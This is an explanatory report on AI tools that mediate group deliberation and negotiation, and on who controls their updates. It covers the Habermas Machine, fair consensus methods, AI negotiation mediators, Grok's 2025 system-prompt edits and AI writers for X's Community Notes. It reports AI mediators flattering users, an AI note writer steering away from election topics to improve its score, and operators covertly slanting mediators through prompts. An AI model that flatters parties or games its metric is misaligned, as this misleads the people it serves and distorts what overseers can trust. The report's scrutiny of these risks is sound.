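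Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 machine did nothing to make its drafts diverse except stop the model from proposing exactly the same text twice. They write that the drafts would ideally reflect majority and minority views in proportion to how many people hold them. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives that deliberate for people, cites a method by Fish and colleagues for choosing a set of statements that represents participants' opinions proportionally, with formal guarantees.

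A model can also add ideas that nobody in the group had. The explainer *habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea no participant had suggested. By the end, four of the five participants agreed that the government should not fine people who don't vote, and the fifth still dissented.

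A designer who favours a particular compromise could have the model suggest it to every group, and the groups would seem to have reached it independently. One line in the system prompt would be enough. The participants' votes would still be genuine, and a good human mediator might have suggested the same compromise. An auditor who sees only the winning statements can't detect the designer's influence. With the losing drafts from many groups, the auditor could look for ideas that keep appearing although participants rarely raise them. The auditor could also add a draft written by a participant and see whether it wins.

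### Fairness in the writing itself

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that methods like the Habermas Machine can give the language model a new form of agenda control, because these methods consider fairness only after the model has written the drafts. Their own method applies a fairness rule during the writing.

A language model writes text in pieces, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next piece a probability. Blair and Larson represent each participant by a model prompted with that person's written opinion, and take a high probability from that model as a sign that the text suits the person. A model prompted with everyone's opinions generates a few likely next pieces. The software then scores statements by how well they suit the participant they suit least, and searches for the one with the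 highest score.

For example, two residents need an ending for "The site should become". The model for the resident who wants homes gives "housing" a probability of 0.60, "a park" 0.05 and "a park with some homes" 0.20. The other resident's model gives them 0.05, 0.60 and 0.15. Choosing the highest average would select housing or the park, which tie at about 0.33. Blair and Larson's rule compares the lower of each ending's two probabilities and selects the park with some homes, because its lower probability is 0.15 and the others' is 0.05.

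Checking every possible statement would take too long, so one version extends only the four most promising unfinished texts at each step. Another looks four pieces of text ahead. Looking ahead lets the software accept a controversial opening if a suitable qualification follows, whereas it might otherwise keep choosing noncommittal words to avoid upsetting anyone.

Blair and Larson can prove a form of fairness only for a version that picks a statement by lot. If four of five participants value only statement A and the fifth values only statement B, the lottery has a four-in-five chance of picking A and a one-in-five chance of picking B. No subgroup could do better for its members by allocating its share of the chances itself. Blair and Larson have no such proof for the versions most users would want, which produce a single statement.

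They tested those versions on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. The score below is roughly the number of equally likely options that the worst-served participant's model would choose among at each step. A lower score means the text fits that person's opinion better.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keeping the four best unfinished texts | 2.87 |
| Looking four pieces ahead | 4.18 |
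| Best of four ordinary drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine rebuilt with prompts | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The comparison favours the new methods, because their search was guided by much the same measure later used to judge the results. Llama 3.1 8B also both wrote and scored their statements, while a different model wrote the original machine's. Blair and Larson suggest this difference may explain the original machine's poor score. It is also unclear whether the measure matches people's judgements. Blair and Larson compared it with the ratings that 42 people gave to statements about abortion and found a positive correlation, which they described as somewhat low. The correlation improved as the model received more of each person's opinion.

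The method doesn't fully solve the problem of missing drafts either. The rule still chooses among a few pieces of text that the base model generates, so a position the model rarely begins to express is unlikely to appear. The proof for the lottery covers only the statements that the software considered, and Blair and Larson show that leaving some out can make the result worse by any factor, however large. But an auditor given the same models and opinions could work out why the software chose one continuation over another. Blair and Larson would use the generated statements only as material for discussion until people understand the method better.

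### Agreement as the goal

Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine has a narrow idea of democracy built into it, an objection that would apply even if its statements were perfectly fair. In his view, it overemphasises agreement, confines participation to private writing and ranking, and divides deliberation into separate tasks in which people only supply opinions and judge drafts. He adds that Google gains if the machine makes AI look less risky, because the public may then demand less regulation. Examining the design can't show whether this claim about Google's interests is true, but commissioners should know what a supplier stands to gain.

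In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can help people deliberate but thinks an artificial generator of consensus may raise problems about the nature of agreement and moral inclusivity. According to Zaghouani, Volpe points out that Habermas did not argue for organising deliberation around the goal of consensus. The designers say they named the machine after Habermas because he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. But a theory about ideal conditions doesn't justify training software to produce agreement in 15 minutes.

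Suppose a group splits three to two over lowering the voting age, and all five endorse a statement about improving civic education. The statement is accurate, but a minister who reads it could conclude that the dispute over the voting age had faded.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean consensus. The machine could report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would prepare the group for a vote or a negotiation. They describe systems like this as highly customisable because they run on language models. A new prompt can change what the generative model writes. But the reward model was trained on people's rankings of statements of common ground, so it would still give the highest score to the draft it predicts people will like most. A draft that describes the dispute might score lower than one that smooths it over, so changing the goal would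 probably require new training data or another way of choosing among drafts.

The treatment of dissenters is a stronger answer to the critics. After the opening round, the statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, and after the critiques they tended to give minority views more than that. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and the privacy that Palomo Hernández criticises may have helped, since nobody had to disagree in front of others. But the researchers measured weight by using software to compare the statements with people's opinions for similarity in meaning, and dissenters might still feel that a statement similar to their opinions left out what mattered most to them.

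Zaghouani proposes scoring statements on endorsement and also on how well they cover each cluster of opinion, how well they represent small groups, and how much important criticism they omit. Suppose draft A scores 0.90 for endorsement and 0.60 for omitted criticism, and draft B scores 0.75 and 0.10. On endorsement alone, A ranks higher. Subtracting half the omission score from the endorsement score gives A 0.60 and B 0.70, so B ranks higher. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Zaghouani would have facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for them before the deliberation begins.

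### The opinions a base model brings

Designers usually start from a base model already trained on a huge body of text, and the model's tendencies can carry over into the mediator. The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model. A supplier could now build a similar system by prompting a commercial chatbot.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that a language model's answers to international survey questions were closest to the opinions of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer from another country's perspective moved its answers, though sometimes towards stereotypes. More recently, the chatbots that advised simulated Japanese voters and the editing models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way as one another, whichever company made them. Adding one sentence could weaken or reverse an editing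 model's shift, so a supplier can probably change a mediator's slant easily. A commissioner should test a supplier's claim that "we told it to be neutral".

Getting a model to represent a particular person is harder than pushing it towards one side. Blair and Larson told a model that someone favoured stricter gun laws, then compared the probabilities it gave to two sentences, one calling for "more" strict background checks and the other for "less" strict ones. The instruction had its largest effect at the word that differed, and much less effect on an unrelated remark about a favourite colour. Prompts can therefore have a precise effect, but the results only weakly matched 42 people's actual ratings, so prompts don't reliably capture what someone thinks.

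Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a specific task, did better than prompting in the Habermas Machine experiments. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, each participant's opinion and asked it to predict how that person would rank the drafts. Its predictions were better than chance but significantly worse than those of the small reward model, which was trained on people's actual rankings. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, and newer models may predict as well as the reward model, so a supplier that relies on prompting should show its own comparison with a fine-tuned model.

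These studies tested survey answers, voting advice, edits and predictions. They don't show how much of a base model's slant survives in a group statement. Participants may reject a slanted draft, but only if the ballot also contains a less slanted one that they like better.

### What to ask a supplier

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that designers should state choices like these openly, so that people can judge whether the choices are legitimate and, where relevant, consent to them. A commissioner can most easily insist on this before signing a contract.

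The supplier should be able to say how many people supplied the preferences, how it recruited them, and how accurately the reward model predicts rankings, both overall and for each main group in the consultation. If the tool has no reward model, the commissioner should ask whether it writes more than one draft and, if so, how one is chosen.

The commissioner should ask for the exact question that the raters answered. The resulting mediator could be quite different depending on whether they were asked "Do you agree with this statement?", "Is this statement fair to everyone in the group?" or "Is this statement well written?" The supplier should explain which drafts it left out of the training data and why, because those omissions affect what the model later proposes.

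The supplier should say how many drafts the model writes for each group and what keeps them varied. The contract can require the supplier to hand over the losing drafts with their predicted rankings and to let participants put their own drafts on the ballot.

The supplier should name the base model and its version, and provide the full system prompt. It can then run the same set of opinions through a base model from another company. If the two models' statements differ in substance, participants should see both.

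The supplier should also say whether it will use the participants' rankings to train later versions. Participants should know this before they start writing, because their rankings could then influence which drafts other groups see.

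## Brokering agreements between parties

A coordination tool serves parties who each have something to lose, such as a landlord and a tenant, two companies or two governments. An AI system that mediates between them drafts text for others to accept, as the Habermas Machine does, but it also gains access to information each side would hide from the other, such as the lowest price a seller would take. The deal it proposes binds whoever signs it, whereas most consultations end in advice. It may later check whether both sides keep their promises.

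The parties can refuse what an AI mediator proposes, which protects them from any deal worse than no deal. But they may still accept a poor deal when a better one was available, and sometimes only the mediator has the information that would reveal the better one.

### What the mediator learns

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a system that interviews one party before talks begin, a stage that many professional mediators skip. They asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the software for 8 to 10 minutes, and the other 18 to a professional mediator. One part of the software estimated 11 things about each student, including their priorities, their emotional state and whether they tended to compete or cooperate. Its typical error was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the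 human mediators.

The software also flattered people more often, with affirming remarks in about 37 per cent of its messages, compared with 19 per cent of the human mediators'. Students who had used it then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important. The groups were small, but Bergen and Kraus took this as a sign that the software's users were becoming more attached to their positions. In a second study, new instructions cut the share of affirming messages to about 17 per cent. A few lines in a system prompt could therefore make a party more or less stubborn before talks start.

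Each interview covers one party, so separate copies of the system can prepare all the parties at once. An operator who ran all the copies would have a profile of every party and know which was most likely to give way.

### One proposal out of three

Suppose the mediator has learned how much each side values every possible outcome.

| Outcome | Side A | Side B | Total | Product of the gains over no deal |
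|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 | 2 | 4 | – |
| Deal 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Deal 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Deal 3 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 1 × 6 = 6 |

Both sides prefer any of the three deals to no deal. All three are efficient, meaning neither side can do better without the other doing worse. They also have the same total, so if the software looks for the highest total, a tie-break such as "take the first deal on the list" decides whether side A gets 8 or 3. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule, which is to multiply the two sides' gains over having no deal and choose the deal with the largest product. Here that is Deal 2.

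Nash wanted a result that doesn't depend on the units each side uses to express its values. The highest-total rule fails this test. If the software doubled the scores it gave A's interview answers, the totals would become 19, 17 and 14, and Deal 1 would win outright although A's preferences hadn't changed. Nash's rule would still pick Deal 2, with a product of 24 against 12 for each of the others. Whoever converts interviews into scores can therefore influence which deal a mediator picks if it maximises the total. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, limited this problem by giving each side 100 points to divide among the issues.

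If a mediator shows B only Deal 1, B compares the 3 it would get from the deal with the 2 it would get by refusing, and accepts. B can't work out that deals worth 5 and 8 to it were possible, because only A and the mediator know what A would have accepted. By contrast, voters offered a single school budget can at least imagine a smaller one.

If a housing platform settled 100 such disputes and always broke the tie in the landlord's favour, landlords would collect 800 points and tenants 300. Under Nash's rule, landlords would collect 600 and tenants 500. Every tenant would have agreed freely in both cases, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that a mediator is fair.

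Renegotiation offers limited protection. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) studies bargaining between AI systems that act for people. It proves that, under its assumptions, a side willing to renegotiate can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient deal, but that renegotiation guarantees nothing more. In the table that minimum is 3 for each side, so renegotiation doesn't settle who gets the 8.

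### Why parties accept a tilted suggestion

Game theorists call an outcome stable if neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. When several outcomes are stable, self-interest doesn't determine which one the parties will reach, but a mediator both sides trust can settle it by naming one.

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) gives the example of two companies choosing a format for their negotiating software. If both choose ordinary language, the first company gets a payoff of 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. Both matching outcomes are stable because neither company would gain by switching alone.

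A mediator could promise to pay 8 to any company that chooses ordinary language while the other doesn't. Each company then earns more by choosing ordinary language, whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. The same offer for the structured format would have led both to choose that instead. An auditor who checked only the payments would find none in either case. Madmon and Tennenholtz also describe a fairer method, in which the mediator in effect tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both companies. Each gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the advice. But the companies would need some way to check the coin toss.

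The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a suggestion can carry so much weight. He treated the white line down the centre of a road as a mediator, and thought it could probably lie well to one side before the drivers with less room would gain by ignoring it. According to Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, later theorists credited Schelling with being the first to point out the strategic importance of firm commitments. A mediator that commits to a single proposal has more power than one that would make another, because a party that refuses can't expect a better offer.

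The layout of a screen may influence which deal people reach. The American Economic Association describes an experiment from 2014 in which pairs of players bargained by computer over disks on a board. If both claimed the same disk and neither gave way in time, both got nothing. The disks' positions did not affect their value, but suggestive placement still seemed to skew the results. Software that displays one side's preferred deal first might have a similar effect.

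Human mediators aren't neutral either. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, studied eight cases, including Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan in 1966, and treated the mediator as a power with its own interests. India and Pakistan knew who their mediator was, but two firms using a negotiation platform may not know that one of them is the operator's largest customer.

### Working from a single text

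Diplomats sometimes let a mediator draft the agreement. At Camp David in 1978, American officials wrote a draft agreement between Egypt and Israel, asked each side what was wrong with it, then revised it and asked again. Roger Fisher and William Ury, who describe the method in *Getting to Yes* (1981), count about 23 drafts in 13 days. Neither side had to make a concession until the end, when each could accept or reject the whole text.

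The method gives the drafter a lot of influence, because the drafter decides which criticisms to accept and when to stop revising. Egypt and Israel had their own lawyers to read each draft and could compare it with the previous one. A tenant dealing with a chatbot may have neither a lawyer nor the earlier drafts.

*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulates a mediator that repeatedly picks two groups and offers them a merged text until a majority supports one version. A single setting controls whether the mediator tends to start with groups near the centre of opinion or at the edges. When it favoured the edges, the final text was further from what its supporters had originally wanted. Prompting also affected speed. A mediator that wrote ten drafts and kept the best needed about 5 rounds to find a majority, compared with 7.5 for one that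 wrote a single draft. The simulations used short sentences about global warming and assumed that the mediator knew everyone's ideal text and that nobody lied about it.

Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator by asking 164 people to play an online seller in an angry dispute over a basketball jersey. An AI system played the buyer, and the two sides argued over a refund, two bad reviews and apologies. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had none. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side valued the issues.

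The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. In one message, it proposed that the buyer either apologise and get a store credit, or return the jersey for a refund and pay the postage. A proposal this specific settles many details that two angry people might not question.

The AI's advantage in joint gains grew when the two sides cared about different things, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. The parties walked away from 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 58 per cent with a human one and 54 per cent with none, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were novices, so the study doesn't show how the software compares with professionals. They also earned a bonus based on how much of the possible joint gain the parties achieved,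 however it was split. That bonus gives a mediator no reason to prefer Deal 2 in the table to Deal 1.

### Forethought's sketches

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, contains the most detailed plans for tools of this kind. Of the six technologies it describes, one would help groups of 3 to 300 people make decisions quickly, another would settle disputes, a third would introduce people who could benefit from working together, and a fourth would compare public institutions' claims with their internal records.

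The other two deal directly with private bargaining. In automated negotiation, each side has an AI delegate that learns that side's wishes and argues on its behalf. The delegates communicate through a neutral mediator run by a trusted third party. The mediator receives both sides' secrets, keeps them confidential and searches for deals that both would like. In confidential monitoring, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor to check whether one of them is keeping its side of a deal. The auditor reads that organisation's files, gives both sides a report that answers agreed questions, and then deletes the files.

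Forethought admits that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. In the best-known proof, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, no procedure can, in general, ensure that every worthwhile sale happens without an outside subsidy. In the table, A could claim that having no deal is worth 6 to it instead of 2, and Nash's rule would then pick Deal 1. But if B also told this lie, none of the deals would give both sides at least 6, and the talks would fail. Forethought hopes for a design in which lying is rarely worthwhile, or in which it is hard to tell when it would be.

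The sketches also describe serious harms. Large companies could use these tools to fix prices or collude against the public, criminals could cooperate more easily, and a small group could plan a coup. Some people would get the tools earlier than others, and wealthy users might benefit most because the tools may be expensive to run. One reader commented that power would gather with whoever controls the place where people make agreements. This concern bears more directly on capture, because an operator could skew even legal deals.

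Forethought supports "defense-favoured" projects, but calls faster progress on coordination tools in general "somewhat fraught". It wants developers to choose versions that help people protect themselves against abuse more than they help abusers. It sees little risk of misuse in open group facilitation or in widely available software that finds loopholes in constitutions and company charters. However, it gives no test for deciding which projects qualify and says it isn't yet sure which are best.

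Most of this is still a proposal. Group facilitation is the furthest along, and the sketches cite the Habermas Machine and a commercial service called Chord. Current models can do basic versions of most steps in settling a dispute, but they haven't been shown to be as neutral as the full design requires. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet, and suggests starting with questions such as where to set the office thermostat. It considers confidential monitoring even harder technically. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues (2023) identify the mediator's own strategic behaviour as a weakness of existing methods for binding parties to a deal.

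### Terms to agree before talks start

A mediator should show both sides several efficient deals at once. B would then see that Deal 1 in the table was not the only possibility. But B would also learn that A might settle for 3, and could hold out for Deal 3. If the parties don't want to reveal that much, an independent reviewer could see the full list instead.

The parties can avoid deadlock over the list by agreeing on the selection rule before they disclose anything. The published rule should include how the software breaks ties, how it turns answers into scores, and what it assumes each side would get without a deal. The parties can also choose the rule themselves. In *CoopEval* (2026), a test of AI agents in situations that tempt them not to cooperate, each player proposed a design for a mediator. The players then voted for every design they could accept, and the software picked one at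 random from the most popular.

Each side should be able to bring its own adviser, human or AI, but AI advisers can choose badly. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants shopping for customers tended to accept early offers. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the value customers got fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest giving an AI adviser three or four deals in random order rather than a hundred. An adviser is less likely to share the mediator's blind spots if it comes from a different supplier. If one side can't afford an adviser, whoever commissions the system could pay for one.

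Finally, the contract should limit what the mediator keeps. If it has a record that a tenant settled for 3 last year, it can offer the same tenant 3 again. The body that monitors the deal doesn't need to know either side's lowest acceptable offer, so a separate organisation could do the monitoring. Deleting everything immediately would destroy any evidence that the mediator's choice of deal was biased. An outside custodian could keep a sealed copy of each side's disclosures and the full list of deals until the deadline for complaints has passed, then delete both.

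## Changing the system after people rely on it

When two companies agree on how an AI mediator will choose a deal, their agreement protects them only as long as the operator doesn't change the software. If an update changes how the software turns their answers into scores, the mediator can pick different deals even though the published rule stays the same.

Control of updates can matter more than control of the first design, because whoever updates a system can undo the original design, and the original designer usually can't stop them. The first version also gets the most scrutiny, from the commissioner who tests it, journalists who write about it, and people deciding whether to join. By the fifth version, participants have contributed comments and made contacts that they would lose by leaving, and they trust the tool because of how it behaved before. If 90 per cent of participants called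 version 1 fair, the council may still have that figure on its website when version 5 is running.

Banning updates would also block improvements and repairs. Twitter needed an update to replace majority rule with bridging in 2022, and Polis needed one to fix a bug that for 16 months had switched off its formula for choosing statements.

### Six levers

An operator can change the results of a running tool in at least six ways, and participants may not notice most of them.

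| Lever | Example of a change | What participants might notice |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A new sentence tells the mediator to stress costs | Nothing, unless the operator publishes the prompt |
| Model version | The supplier withdraws the model that the council tested | A different writing style |
| Thresholds | A note needs a score of 0.45 to appear instead of 0.40 | Fewer notes, with no reason given |
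| Eligibility | Software may now write notes as well as people | Unfamiliar authors |
| Funding | The operator stops paying for translation | Fewer contributions in some languages |
| Off switch | The operator closes the tool, or ends a right to vote on its rules | The closure, perhaps after the decision |

### Facebook's votes on its own rules

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let its users vote on some updates. The company had introduced new terms of service, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, threatened to complain to the US Federal Trade Commission. Facebook went back to its old terms and gave users 30 days to review two replacement documents, which then passed in a four-day vote, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*.

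Under the rules described in DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012), Facebook put a proposed change to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 substantive comments. The company promised to follow the result if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. In 2009 that threshold was 60 million people, and ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that the company said it would lower it. Researchers at the time called the vote "democracy theatre".

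In June 2012, when Facebook had 900 million members, a vote was still binding only if 30 per cent of them, about 270 million people, took part. According to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012), 342,632 voted on a new set of changes. A critique published by the Oxford Internet Institute called the vote a farce and contrasted it with a democratic election, in which voters learn when and where to vote.

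That November, Facebook announced that it wanted to end the voting. It put this proposal to users in December, along with a plan to share their data with partners such as Instagram. Users could not vote for the data sharing and also vote to keep their right to vote. Silicon Republic reports that 589,141 people, or 88 per cent of voters, chose to keep the existing documents, while 79,731 voted for the changes. Turnout was under 0.07 per cent of users, and Facebook treated the result as advice and ended the voting. According to HumanIPO, it planned to replace the votes with a question-and-answer feature.

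A quorum usually protects existing rules because nothing changes if too few people vote, but under Facebook's quorum, the company's proposals took effect if too few people voted. In the school budget votes that Romer and Rosenthal studied, the law sets the fallback, whereas Facebook's fallback was the company's own proposal. A user who never heard about the vote therefore helped the company as much as one who voted for the changes. To block the December proposal, opponents needed about 450 times as many people to vote as did, within a week. The quorum also rose from 60 million people to 300 million as the site grew.

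Facebook had a reasonable argument for some kind of quorum, since 669,000 self-selected voters may not represent a billion users. But it could have learned what its users wanted by putting the same question to a random sample, without needing 300 million of them to vote. If 88 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen users had opposed the changes, the margin of error would have been about two percentage points.

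The change was imposition rather than capture because anyone could see it, but it also removed the users' only formal way to stop the next change.

### Two changes to Grok

At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers questions on X. Grok's maker, xAI, said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that for several hours Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even in answers to unrelated questions.

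xAI called the edit unauthorised and said that whoever made it had got round the company's review process. It did not say who that was, according to Neowin (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, invite feedback on every change, prevent employees from editing prompts without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

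Users discovered the May edit because it was clumsy. If it had only made Grok's answers about South Africa slightly more alarming, few would have noticed. Even after users found it, outsiders couldn't tell how much of Grok's behaviour it had caused. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

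In July, xAI's own changes caused Grok to post antisemitic messages and praise Hitler. The company had added an instruction to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The posts appeared on 8 July, and The Decoder reported that xAI reversed the prompt changes. In an apology four days later, xAI mainly blamed a different update, to code that runs before the language model. It said this code had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok more likely to echo extremist views in users' posts.

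Because xAI had started publishing the prompts in May, outsiders could quickly see one possible cause in July. They couldn't check xAI's explanation, because it concerned code outside the prompt. Publication also let them comment on a change but not stop it, since xAI decided whether to keep it.

### How software came to write half the notes

On 1 July 2025, X announced that anyone could build an AI program to propose Community Notes, under the slogan "Humans still in charge" (The Week, 2025). The first AI writer joined on 2 September. Human contributors still rate every note, and the bridging rule still decides which notes readers see.

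*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by X staff (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), describes the entry rules. A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98 per cent free of abuse. A model trained on past ratings also has to predict that enough of the notes will seem helpful. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to submit notes for people to rate.

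After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate:

(helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all notes counted

Suppose a program has 100 recent notes that count. Raters have found 15 helpful and five unhelpful, and the rest are undecided. Subtracting the unhelpful notes from the helpful ones gives a hit rate of 10 per cent, so the program can submit 50 notes a day. At 20 per cent it could submit 500. Human writers average about 1.4 per cent on the same measure, so a program needs a much higher rate than theirs to write at scale.

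This limit can change which subjects the notes cover. In the newsletter Agents of Influence, the builder of an AI writer that checks rumours about American elections describes this happening. The bot's notes on political claims often failed to win agreement from both sides, so it began writing about health to improve its numbers. Its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, did well, while notes explaining that COVID vaccines are safe got a hostile reception. A quota based on agreement rewards writers who avoid elections, even though X never told anyone to avoid them.

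X's own program, the Community Writer, is by far the largest AI writer. It drafts notes with two models, Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data. Other models then discard drafts that contributors are unlikely to find helpful. The program checks the ratings of its submitted notes every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. A note usually needs about ten ratings before X can display it.

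In June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer proposed 41 per cent of all notes and wrote 52 per cent of those that X displayed. It used only 22 per cent of contributors' ratings. These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can check them because X publishes the notes and ratings.

A few accounts quickly came to write a large share of Community Notes on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10 per cent of the notes visible each day in November 2025. Indicator found that eight accounts were writing 50.3 per cent by the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people behind them as hobbyists and researchers. But X operates several accounts for the Community Writer, so the company probably ran some of the eight. R Street Institute, which studied data up to March 2026, said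 in *AI Writers on Community Notes* that the operators' identities were unknown, and warned that a few high-volume operators could game the system or introduce a consistent bias.

Supporters can point to better results. R Street found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. On political subjects, it displayed 15.8 and 5.7 per cent. The number of notes that people wrote each month stayed fairly steady, so there was little sign that the programs were driving volunteers away. Raters most often complained that AI notes were unnecessary, in many cases because the program had corrected a joke. Miller and colleagues report that humans had proposed no note for 42 per cent of the posts that had a displayed note.

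X's principle is that users, not the company, decide which notes appear. Users still vote on the notes, but X now writes two-fifths of the notes they vote on. In 2024, X would have had to influence thousands of volunteers to change the tone, sources or subjects of most notes. Now it could do much of that by retraining one model. The bridging rule would probably stop notes that openly favour one side, but it would be less likely to stop a program that wrote accurate notes about one party's mistakes and ignored the other's. Social Media Today sees a further risk in Elon Musk's efforts to make Grok "less woke". The Community Writer's code is public, and there is no evidence that X has used the program to favour a side.

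According to ISD, people trust Community Notes partly because volunteers write them. X labels AI notes on the rating form and on each note's own page. A reader who only glances at an AI note under a post may still think a volunteer wrote it.

### When switching back does not undo the change

In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, added posts from other accounts and changed the order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to test whether the algorithm changes people's opinions. Without X's involvement, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

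Some participants therefore had the algorithm switched on, some had it switched off, and the others kept their existing feed. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that matter most to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
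| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. Gauthier and colleagues found that Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift in opinion, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

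The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. Among political posts, it favoured conservative ones. People who had it switched on began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would stay in their feeds after they switched back. After the experiment, conservative accounts supplied about 24% of the posts in these users' chronological feeds, compared with about 15% for people who had used the chronological feed throughout.

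The experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. Those who had it switched off were already using it before the study, some perhaps for years, while those who had it switched on had previously chosen to avoid it. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a desire for control. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and most participants self-reported whether they stuck to their assigned feed.

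Some effects do fade. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X. Those who saw more felt angrier and sadder during the experiment, and those who saw fewer felt less so, but neither effect was significant afterwards. A change in mood doesn't alter what the feed shows, whereas a newly followed account keeps supplying posts.

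Reversing an update may therefore restore the software without undoing its effects. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, opinions drift back once the AI stops editing messages. But the model leaves out the possibility that people change whom they listen to, as Gauthier and colleagues' participants did. In a consultation, restoring the old summariser won't undo the changes people made when they softened their comments after reading a slanted summary, or bring back those who have left.

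### Procedures for safer updates

Every published result should carry a version number that covers the system prompt, the model, the thresholds and the eligibility rules, since a change to any of these can alter the result. A public log should list the date, reason and approver of each change. If Grok's answers had carried version numbers, outsiders could have checked whether its answer about the Holocaust came from the edited prompt.

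Approval should also apply only to the version people approved. X does this in Collaborative Notes, a feature it introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the system decides whether to revise it. Each revision counts as a new note and needs new ratings.

That protection has serious drawbacks. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Only 41 per cent of people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The final versions were better than the first drafts on average, but many got worse along the way. Only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes earned "helpful" status, compared with 9.0 per cent of notes by people and 14.1 per cent of other AI notes. The main obstacle seemed to be too few ratings.

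De and colleagues suggest applying the old ratings to the new version, with a correction based on people who rated both. For example, if those people scored the new version 0.1 lower on average, the operator could lower everyone else's old ratings by 0.1. A council that replaces its summariser could similarly ask a few dozen earlier participants to rate the old and new summaries of the same comments.

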